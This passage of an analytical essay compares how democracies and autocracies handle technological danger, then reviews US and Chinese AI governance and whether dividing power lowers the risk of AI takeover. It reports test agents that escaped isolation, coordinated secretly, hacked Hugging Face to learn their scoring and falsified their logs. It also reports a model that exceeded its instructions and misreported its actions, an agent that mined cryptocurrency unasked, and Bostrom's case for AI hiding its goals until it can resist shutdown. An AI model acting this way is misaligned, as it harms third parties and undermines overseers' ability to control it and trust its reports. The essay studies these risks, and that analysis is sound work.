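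Democracy's effect is hard to separate from the effects of the things that usually accompany it. Costa (2012), in *Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, notes that researchers have also linked lower death tolls to higher incomes, less inequality and less corruption. Income matters a great deal. The overwhelming majority of the 1.35 million people killed by natural hazards between 1996 and 2015 lived in low- and middle-income countries, according to *Poverty & Death*, a report by the UN's disaster office, UNDRR.

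Bangladesh shows how much preparation can achieve under different governments. In April 1991, two months after a free election, a cyclone killed about 138,000 people there. The country built more shelters and improved its warnings. A similarly powerful cyclone in November 2007 killed about 3,400, although an unelected, army-backed government was in power. Six months later, a cyclone killed roughly 138,000 people in neighbouring Myanmar, where the military rulers delayed foreign aid for weeks.

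### Exaggerated growth

Researchers have better evidence that autocracies publish false information, because they can check official growth figures against satellite data that governments cannot easily manipulate. Towns get brighter at night as their economies grow, so if every government reported honestly, the same increase in light should go with roughly the same increase in reported output. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, found that autocracies reported more growth than democracies for the same increase in light.

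The data cover 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute. The measure of democracy comes from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent, so true growth of 2 percent is reported as 2.7 percent. After 20 years, such a country would claim its economy had grown by 70 percent when it had grown by 49 percent.

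Martinez (2017), an earlier draft, reports that the gap is larger when growth is low, before elections, and after a country has lost its eligibility for foreign aid, all times when a government has more reason to exaggerate. The gap could arise without exaggeration if autocracies had industries that produce more output for the same amount of light, but a country's mix of industries is unlikely to change just before an election.

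The night-lights data are the strongest statistical evidence that autocracies distort information, and they agree with the finding that official COVID-19 death tolls fell further short of the truth in more autocratic countries. But lying about growth is different from hiding a chemical leak. We also can't tell from night lights whether local officials are deceiving the ruler, as they did during China's Great Leap Forward, or the ruler is deceiving everyone else.

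### Do autocrats govern for the long term?

Olson argued that a secure ruler can be expected to look after a country as an owner would. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) looked for such rulers in more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2019. It combined six of V-Dem's expert ratings into a measure of "long-term benevolence". Three concern public services: equal access to schooling, equal access to health care, and spending on public goods rather than favours to particular groups. The other three concern how leaders make decisions, including whether they give reasons for new policies and listen to counterarguments.

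Democracies scored higher in every decade. After allowing for geography, religion and legal history, the difference was about 0.9 to 1.6 standard deviations. In the 2010s, Singapore was the only autocracy among the top 20 countries, and Paraguay was the only democracy among the bottom 20.

The obvious weakness of this measure is that it includes listening to counterarguments, which is almost part of the definition of democracy. Millemaci and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the three ratings of public services, and most of their results held. But the shorter measure did not help to predict how much governments would later invest, as the full one had. Neither measure covers dangerous technology, and a government can provide excellent schools while neglecting reactor safety, as Japan's did.

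Growth rates show a different pattern from benevolence. The table gives average yearly growth over ten-year periods in countries that stayed democratic or autocratic throughout.

| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Country-decades | 291 | 450 |
| Average growth | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation | 1.8 points | 3.4 points |
| Worst decade | −4.5% a year | −13.3% a year |
| Best decade | 10.5% a year | 13.3% a year |

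Growth varied almost twice as much among autocracies as among democracies, as Sah's theory of fallible rulers predicts. The difference remains large without the high-income countries, so it doesn't simply come from comparing rich democracies with poor autocracies. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found more direct support for Sah's theory in 2005. They studied leaders who died in office and found that growth changed after autocrats died but not after democratic leaders did.

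Autocracies' wider spread in growth rates matters more for very bad outcomes than their lower average does. If growth followed a normal distribution with the figures in the table, about 16 percent of autocratic decades would have average growth below −2 percent a year, compared with 0.8 percent of democratic ones. If autocracies had the same average as democracies but kept their own spread, the share would still be about 10 percent. Real growth rates do not follow a normal distribution exactly, so these percentages are only illustrations.

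Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) found in *The Personalist Penalty* that personalist regimes account for most of autocracies' lower average growth. Between 1961 and 2010, growth averaged 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.31 percent in autocracies with working institutions, and 1.37 percent in personalist autocracies. Over fifty years, an extra percentage point of annual growth makes a country about 64 percent richer than it would otherwise be. However, growth varied more in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies, so a ruling party or junta may bring average growth close to the democratic level without removing the extra risk of a very bad decade.

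The estimated penalty for personalist rule depends on how researchers measure personalism. Blattman and colleagues found a statistically significant penalty in only three of their seven main comparisons. The six measures of personalist rule agree poorly, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.46, and Mao does not qualify as a personalist ruler under some of them. Way and Weeks based their finding about nuclear weapons on one such index, with a related classification for the years after 1999, so a different measure might give a weaker result.

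### Why rare catastrophes are out of reach

Studies of many countries work for frequent, moderate harms, and they provide some evidence about the decision to seek nuclear weapons. They cannot show whether autocracies cause more technological catastrophes, because too few have occurred.

Suppose a democracy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and an autocracy has a 2 in 1,000 chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about 2.8² × (0.001 + 0.002)/0.001² years of observation for each kind of government, or roughly 23,500. With 170 countries, half of them democracies, collecting that much data would take almost 280 years, during which there would be about 70 catastrophes. The technological disasters Yamamura studied are so common that a few hundred years of observation for each group would be enough to detect a doubling.

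Common accidents and rare catastrophes often have different causes, so researchers often cannot use one to predict the other. Bus companies and mines in most countries have to deal with inspectors, insurers and injured customers, but a secret weapons laboratory may face none of these, even in a democracy. The United States had far safer roads than most countries while it was releasing radioactive iodine over farms near Hanford.

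The wide spread of growth rates among autocracies is the most suggestive result for catastrophes, since it directly concerns extreme outcomes. But economies usually collapse for reasons that have little to do with technology. In the 2010s, war shrank Yemen's economy by more than 10 percent a year, and disastrous economic management did the same to Venezuela's.

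## How have the United States and China handled dangers from AI so far?

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so the record consists of near misses and decisions about what to test, release and disclose. In the best-documented near miss, in July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction) escaped from a test at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody has reported a Chinese incident on that scale, though the public would be less likely to hear of one.

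### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could attack software. Some ran on an unreleased model, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Three investigators from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and were looking for a way to pass anyway. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

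The agents also falsified parts of their own records in about 7 percent of the transcripts METR checked, though only on a small scale. Investigators of earlier technological accidents did not have to allow for machines that tampered with their own logs.

OpenAI decided to run the test, and nobody outside the company had to approve it. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that in earlier weeks the company had ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping and misusing other people's computers. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

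The company announced the incident on 21 July, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. That was ten days after the attack began, about as long as the American government took to admit the Castle Bravo accident. In both cases, those responsible had harmed people they did not control. The harm at Hugging Face was small, since the agents accessed five customer datasets and Hugging Face found no damage to its other services. But Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information about people who cannot vote in California.

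METR could investigate only because OpenAI invited it. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, excluded its own response and planned repairs, and could redact anything not already public. METR reported no important redactions beyond those it had marked. It took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, and it admitted that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It has since called for deeper independent inquiries that would trace such behaviour to a model's training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. One of the investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident was "a major warning shot" and might be the last.

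California's investigators, who had legal powers, learned more about how often such incidents happened. OpenAI told them it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 cases, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta says the company has refused to give details of the rest. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

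The lawsuit relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than modern AI. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it operates. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, but courts can instead count each misled customer as a violation.

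### Decisions inside the companies

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because researchers had raised safety concerns during internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The model could go beyond a user's instructions and then misreport what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and OpenAI confirmed the same day that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

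Here, unlike in the dictator's dilemma, the bad news reached the people in charge, and they acted on it at some cost. But California was already investigating OpenAI, so its managers had more reason than usual to be careful. OpenAI's rules also let its leaders override its internal safety advisers, so they could have gone ahead with the release. And cancelling a release protects customers but doesn't necessarily stop a company from using the model internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, and some used a model that no customer could buy.

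Employees have also warned the public. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, in September, saying that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he thought current models posed little risk.

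These warnings attracted much attention, but none of the three could veto a project. American companies also differ in how much criticism they tolerate. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine developers by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company.

### American law and the race between companies

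The United States has no binding federal law on the safety of advanced AI. On 4 December 2026, the newsletter Transformer described three major proposals in Congress, none of which had passed. States have gone further:

| State | In force | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
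| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | January 2027 | Undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028 |

A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The state laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing, and they do not need a licence to train a powerful model. New York can fine a company at most $1 million for a first violation.

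At the federal level, companies have made promises instead. On 29 September 2026 they signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

The federal government can still stop a model. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to a model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Within days the Commerce Department, citing national security, used its power over exports to order the company to suspend Fable 5, which did not require a vote in Congress. But export controls are an awkward tool for safety because they govern who gets a technology, not whether its maker can control it.

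American companies have meanwhile competed harder than any others. The model of racing by Armstrong and colleagues predicts that competitors will sacrifice safety to avoid coming second. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Some of the new versions depend on what competitors do, so the pressure described in the model is now part of those companies' own rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they favour having the option of a pause, but only if well-funded companies in several countries stop together on terms that everyone can verify.

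The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost", and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) brought it to a wider audience. Americans can read exactly how the promises changed, but no federal law requires the companies to keep the original ones. The freedoms that helped expose the attack on Hugging Face also let several rich companies race one another without permission.

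### China's rules

China started regulating AI services earlier than the United States, and regulates them more tightly. Since 2022, companies have had to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a chatbot or similar service that could have such influence have also had to pass a security assessment. By March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, had registered 346 generative AI services. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video.

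Most of this effort goes into controlling content. A technical standard that officials use to assess chatbots requires testing a model on at least 500 questions it should refuse, and the model must refuse 95 percent of them. Many of the risks the standard lists are political, such as undermining national unity or the socialist system, and a model that is very good at breaking into computers could still pass.

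The 2023 rules also exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so a Chinese company could run a test like OpenAI's without registering the model first. Other laws would apply if its agents attacked someone, and since November 2025 most companies have had four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident. That deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but the reports go to the authorities, who decide what the public hears. California's reports are also confidential, although companies there cannot stop a newspaper or a victim from disclosing an incident.

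Chinese officials take the larger dangers seriously in their published documents. In September 2025, a national standards committee published the second version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, nonbinding guidance that covers loss of human control and the use of AI to help make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 calls for better monitoring of AI risks but sets no limits on what a model may be able to do.

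The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, represents China in discussions with foreign AI safety institutes. It is a network of universities, laboratories and government-linked research bodies, and it cannot block a model's release. Chinese scientists can discuss loss of control over AI openly, whereas a cover-up by party officials would be a taboo subject. In July 2025, Andrew Yao, one of the country's most respected computer scientists, joined foreign colleagues in Shanghai to call for stronger safeguards against such a loss of control.

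### How the developers compare

The *AI Safety Index* is the most recent independent comparison that includes Chinese companies. Seven experts, including Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, graded the companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The overall grade runs from 0 to 4.3 and averages the scores for six areas, three of which appear here.

| Developer | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
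|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D− | F |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

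The American companies score 1.78 on average and the Chinese ones 0.74, but the three highest-scoring American companies account for most of that gap. The other two, Meta and xAI, average 0.99, and xAI scored below two of the three Chinese companies. The lowest score went to a company in France, a democracy with stricter AI laws than the United States. Nine companies are too few to separate the effect of a country's government from the effect of being rich, famous and ahead in AI.

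None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute not covered by the index, published one in 2025. The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' grades mainly reflected the regulations those companies work under. One reviewer described leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity".

The Future of Life Institute's index relies mostly on what companies publish, and the institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. This puts Chinese companies at a disadvantage, because they write safety documents mainly for a regulator, not the public. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, but neither did xAI or Mistral. To reduce the bias, the institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation.

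High grades for testing did not prevent an accident either. The institute judged OpenAI the best of the nine at risk assessment, but about five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such an assessment. A company that never tests whether its models can hack will not have this kind of accident, but it also won't know whether the models it sells can hack.

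### What the shortage of Chinese incidents means

Some Chinese AI incidents have become public. The index's reviewers credited Alibaba with properly addressing one in which its AI acted without permission. In a paper posted at the end of 2025, a team linked to the company described an agent that had started mining cryptocurrency during training without being asked.

There are still far fewer such reports from China than from the United States. If a Chinese developer ran a tenth as many risky tests as OpenAI and lost control equally often per test, it would have 8 incidents to OpenAI's 80. If it published one in ten, the chance that outsiders would hear of none is e^(−0.8), or 45 percent. If it published about a third, as OpenAI did, the chance would be 7 percent. A lack of reports is therefore good evidence of safety only when a company is known to be open, and is otherwise very weak. China's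 handling of SARS and COVID-19 is a reason to suspect that its AI developers are not open, although those cases involved officials more than companies.

Differences in computing capacity make the comparison even harder. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could devote enormous computing power to research, while serving customers used most of his own team's. A company in that position cannot start tens of thousands of experimental agents at once. Its models are also somewhat less capable, so they are less likely to break into anything.

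This shortage comes partly from American restrictions on selling chips to China, so it does not show that Chinese leaders chose to be cautious. It also leaves less money and computing power for safety research. If Chinese companies had as many chips as their American rivals, they might have as many accidents, or more.

Counting incidents also misses a risk that Chinese developers take more often. For many of their best models, they publish the weights, which are the files needed to run and modify a model. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot see what they do or withdraw the model. Mistral and some American companies also publish weights. Open weights also let independent researchers examine a model, so it is not clear that publishing them does more harm than good.

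### Growing secrecy in the United States

American AI work is becoming harder to observe as well. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had used a model widely inside the company before outside evaluators finished testing it. During such internal use, outsiders have little chance to notice a problem, and the staff who could report one depend on the company for their jobs.

Military work adds to the secrecy. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta dropped their bans on military use. Anthropic still refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and lost a contract as a result. But when reporters asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the company's system. The United States accuses Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai of helping the Chinese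 military, which Alibaba and Z.ai deny.

In the most recent example, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December 2026 that unreleased models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography widely used to protect the internet. They had consulted the US government closely about what to disclose and when. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers did not have the same weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027.

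Anthropic and OpenAI have good reasons for withholding the details, since a published method would help criminals before most people could switch. They also told the public that the danger exists and how to avoid it, unlike the officials who released radioactive iodine from Hanford. But according to The New York Times, the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, and the public learned of that request from the newspaper. The companies are also keeping the exact dates of their discoveries secret, so outsiders cannot tell how long the companies and the government knew before warning everyone else.

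## Does it follow that spreading power makes AI safer?

An argument from this history to AI takeover needs four steps:

1. States in which few people held power handled technological danger worse than states that divided it.
2. They did so because frightened subordinates kept quiet and nobody could veto a bad decision.
3. A closed AI project, or a regime that used AI to govern, would suffer from the same silence and lack of vetoes.
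4. Preventing concentrated power would therefore reduce the risk of AI takeover too.

If the argument works, people who fear dictators and people who fear misaligned AI can support the same measures. The two dangers look alike, though they may still need different remedies. A summary of *AI-enabled coups* describes both in the same way: people develop superhuman AI, the AI is either misaligned or controlled by a small group, and it seizes power for itself or for that group. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, says in *New 80k problem profile* that some critics think the distinction would be blurry in practice, because most takeovers would involve both humans and AI systems seeking power.

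The evidence that autocracies handle danger worse is stronger for concealment than for risk-taking, since elected governments also approved the Green Run and let companies sell leaded petrol. Fear and missing vetoes only partly explain the record. Soviet engineers described Chernobyl's control rod flaw in writing, Stalin had heard the case against Lysenko, and Nixon could end the American biological weapons programme quickly because the generals had no veto. In many of the worst cases, including Hanford and Mayak, the people who knew about a danger worked where no outsider could check them. The same could be true of an AI company in a democracy.

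### Secrecy in an AI project

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues against a closed project in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means an AI system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. He expects a company that built one to keep it secret for months, so only a few teams and managers would know what it could do. A few insiders would then have to judge whether it was safe, and most of the world's experts could not check their reasoning.

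Suppose a training method has a subtle flaw, and each expert who studies it has a 5 percent chance of noticing it. If they worked independently, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one of ten insiders would find the flaw, and a 99.4 percent chance with 100 experts. The real gain would be smaller, because experts who have read the same papers tend to miss the same things. But Los Alamos shows why outside review matters. Its physicists, who had been right that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, were wrong about lithium-7, and nobody outside the weapons programme could have caught the mistake.

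However, having more projects does not necessarily reduce secrecy. Rival companies each have a commercial reason to keep secrets, while a single project could in principle publish its research and admit inspectors. OpenAI had many competitors when its agents attacked Hugging Face, but no outsider had to approve the test. Kokotajlo's argument therefore supports spreading power only if having more developers leads to more scrutiny.

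In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, he and five co-authors now recommend many developers and a common limit on their speed. In their scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Nobody builds superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. He and his co-authors do not expect the winner of an unrestrained race to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone. Their plan resembles the earlier example of five laboratories that needed an independent regulator's permission.

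The struggle to concentrate power may also be more dangerous than concentrated power itself. 80,000 Hours points out that if one winner could control everything, powerful people would make riskier bets to avoid losing. In the race model, this would count as a rise in enmity, which can raise the risk of disaster with two rival teams from zero to 50 percent. This is a reason to avoid a struggle for monopoly, but it would not apply to a monopoly that already existed.

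### Fewer hands on the technology

The case for concentration begins with the same race model, in which a single developer has no reason to cut corners. It also draws on the *vulnerable world hypothesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2019. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. According to the hypothesis, continued invention will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless governments become much better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another.

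The danger depends on how many people could use such a weapon. If anyone could afford it and one person in 100 million tried to use it each year, the world's 8 billion people would make 80 attempts a year. If only ten governments could build it and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one would use it that year would be about 1 percent.

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a post by a writer who works on limiting the spread of dangerous AI, applies similar reasoning to superintelligence. Better algorithms make powerful systems cheaper to train, so a government that waits will have to police far more people. Deterrence can work between two nuclear powers, but it fails as the number of actors grows. The writer therefore thinks a central authority must reach superintelligence first and stop everyone else from doing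 so, and imagines the American and Chinese governments acting together. The argument applies to misaligned AI as well as weapons, since any group that trained a superintelligence carelessly could endanger everyone.

A commenter replied that powerful people enjoy dominating others, and that ordinary people gained political power only when firearms let them threaten the powerful. The commenter also welcomed cheap offensive weapons, arguing that a small group could harm an army but never defeat it. This argument is not reassuring if the weapon is a pandemic, which can kill millions of people without defeating an army.

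Bostrom's hypothesis is a good argument for limiting how many people control dangerous systems, but not for trusting those who do. The anthrax at Sverdlovsk escaped from a government facility, so a state monopoly on biological weapons would not have prevented the accident. Bostrom also recognised that the surveillance needed to stop private attacks could help a despot.

Dividing power among many developers may not keep people in control either. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed human participation. They expect that once AI does most jobs better, organisations that keep people in charge will lose to those that do not. No AI system has to plan this, so Bales would not call it a takeover, but people would still lose control. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, adding competitors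 could speed this up.

### Would a ruler fear his own AI?

Many of the hazards in the historical record fell mainly on people other than the ruler. Stalin, for example, was not among those who drank the contaminated water of the Techa River. A misaligned AI, however, might remove the ruler along with everyone else, so both selectorate theory and Olson's theory predict that he would want it to be safe. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that people who hope to seize power may be less willing to use AI if it could turn on them.

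The strength of this fear depends on the ruler's alternatives. Suppose he values total control at 100, losing everything to an AI at 0 and his present position at 60. Using the AI is then worthwhile to him if he thinks the chance of misalignment is below 40 percent. If he is about to lose a war and values his position at only 10, it is worthwhile at any chance below 90 percent. Everyone else would face the same danger without gaining the control he wants. He may also underestimate the risk if advisers who want the project to continue understate it, much as Soviet military intelligence overstated the American threat.

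### A break-even sum

Suppose one closed project has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with misaligned AI. If three independent projects replaced it, and any one of them could cause the catastrophe, the total risk would be 1 − (1 − *p*)³, where *p* is each project's chance of causing it. The total is lower than 10 percent only if *p* is below about 3.5 percent, so each project would have to be about three times as safe as the single one. With ten projects, *p* would have to be below about 1 percent.

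Changing the assumptions changes the threshold a great deal:

| Assumption about the three projects | Break-even risk for each |
|---|---|
| Independent, and one failure is enough | 3.5% |
| Correlation of 0.5, and one failure is enough | 5.2% |
| Correlation of 0.9, and one failure is enough | 8.5% |
| Independent, but at least two must fail | 19.6% |

The two correlated rows account for shared failures in the same way that the earlier table accounted for five judges' shared mistakes, so with a correlation of *r* the total risk is *rp* + (1 − *r*)(1 − (1 − *p*)³). Failures of real AI projects are probably correlated, because the projects use similar methods and hire one another's staff. The more alike the projects are, the less each additional one adds to the total risk.

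If two projects with safe AI could contain a dangerous system built by the third, each project could be almost twice as risky as the monopoly without making the world less safe. People may therefore disagree about centralising AI because they disagree about whether a single misaligned system could overpower all the others.

If one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, people who favor several AI projects over a monopoly have to explain why each project would be so much safer. Outside scrutiny might make each one safer, but according to the race model, competition would make each one more dangerous. No historical case is similar enough for us to judge which effect would be larger.

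### One project in the West

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that merging Western projects would probably reduce racing between companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside a merged project could still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Rivals also sometimes compete to look responsible, and they have a reason to scrutinise one another's systems.

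How merging Western AI projects would affect the race with China is harder to predict. If the West pooled its computing power, it could lengthen its lead and have more time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But a large merged project might be slow and bureaucratic, and China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan. One project would probably have better security than several, but it would also be a more tempting target for spies.

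China's reaction alone could decide whether centralising helps. Suppose three Western projects each carry a 5 percent risk of catastrophe and a Chinese project carries 10 percent. If the risks are independent and one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the total risk is 22.8 percent. Merging the Western projects into one with a 10 percent risk would reduce the total to 19 percent. If China then hurried and its own risk rose to 15 percent, the total would be 23.5 percent, slightly higher than before the merger.

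Forethought concludes that centralising AI development could raise or lower the risk of AI takeover, but guesses that it would be "probably net bad" because a single project tied closely to the American government could help a small group seize permanent power. The project's leaders could later ignore checks and balances written into its rules more easily than they could ignore a competitor. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, has argued that one person taking over the world might be worse than AI doing so.

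These judgements depend partly on how likely misalignment is. The Forethought note puts the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 percent, but acknowledges that the risk of AI takeover could be high enough to outweigh the concern about concentrated power. 80,000 Hours thinks extremely concentrated power would probably be bad overall, but leaves open whether it would raise or lower the other risks from AI. So two of the organisations most worried about concentrated power do not claim that preventing it would reliably prevent AI takeover.

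### If the first failure is final

Democracies' clearest advantage in the historical record is that they learned more openly from accidents, through public inquiries like those after Three Mile Island and Fukushima. That advantage would not help if the first serious AI failure were a takeover, because people would then have no power to hold an inquiry or act on its findings. This is the hardest objection to using the historical record as a guide to AI.

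One reply is that smaller warnings will come first, as the attack on Hugging Face did. Suppose an open society has a 30 percent chance of correcting a fault after each warning, and a closed one has a 5 percent chance. After five independent warnings, the fault would remain 17 percent of the time in the open society and 77 percent in the closed one. After one warning, the figures would be 70 and 95 percent, and with no warning, openness would make no difference.

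Past warnings support this reply only modestly. Warnings went unheeded for 18 months before Three Mile Island and for almost three years before Fukushima, and Bob Peurifoy needed more than a decade to get a dangerous missile off American bombers. If AI systems go from being embarrassing to being uncontrollable within two years, a country that takes ten years to correct a fault will be no safer than one that takes thirty.

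Developers may also get misleading evidence about whether an AI system is safe. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a misaligned system might behave well while it was too weak to stop people from changing it or shutting it down, and pursue its own goals only once it could stop them. Unlike a reactor with a hidden fault, such a system would be concealing the problem on purpose. Developers might fix every failure they saw and mistake the lack of new ones for success.

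People have sometimes acted before a disaster. American microbiologists paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 because of what might go wrong. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In both cases, scientists were free to publish a warning and argue about it. That freedom would still be useful against a danger that allows no second chance. But giving up CFC sprays cost even their manufacturers little, while AI is almost the entire business of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

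### Would AI improve a ruler's information?

AI might fix some of the weaknesses that made autocracies dangerous. An autocrat could have AI systems compare every maintenance log with sensor readings from the machinery, and so learn of a cracked pipe that engineers had been afraid to report because it could hurt their careers.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that AI is more likely to mislead dictators. People who fear the government produce distorted data, so a system trained on it may repeat the official story to the ruler, who may trust it more because it comes from a machine. His decisions then produce more distorted data, and he may never see the bias.

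Farrell later called such arguments "plausibility claims" and recommended the political scientist Eddie Yang's quantitative research as better evidence (*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Crooked Timber, 2023). Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* describes an "authoritarian data problem", in which people change their behaviour under repression and so leave less useful information for training AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds the same problem in censorship software, which runs short of examples of dissent when people stop expressing it. A government could add posts from freer platforms such as Facebook to the training data, but this also has limits.

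Even a well-trained system will make some errors, and *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) points out that someone has to decide how much suspicion should trigger action. Suppose software scans 10 million people for 1,000 plotters. If it catches 90 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, it will flag 900 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. Arresting them all could create many new enemies, but making the software less sensitive would let more plotters escape detection. Officials would face a similar choice with software that looks for dangerous faults in reactors.

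Most of this evidence concerns politics. AI might inform an autocrat well about physical hazards while misleading him about his people, because a pipe's temperature does not depend on who is asking. AI would be least reliable when the hazard is the AI system itself and it is also the source of reports about that hazard. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, falsified parts of their own records.

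In the earlier reactor example, a minister who thought a design had an 80 percent chance of being sound could learn from the engineers' approval because the engineers rejected some bad designs. If a misaligned AI system always passes its own inspection, a minister who was 80 percent confident in the system should be no more confident after a clean report. An elected minister would learn no more from that report than a dictator would.

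### Subordinates who could refuse

AI could also replace the kind of subordinates who have stopped or exposed dangerous decisions. Vasily Arkhipov, who helped prevent the firing of a nuclear torpedo, and Vladimir Pasechnik, who revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme, were both subordinates in a dictatorship. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours, and its leaders needed their cooperation. *AI-enabled coups* warns that an AI workforce could be loyal only to an institution's leaders.

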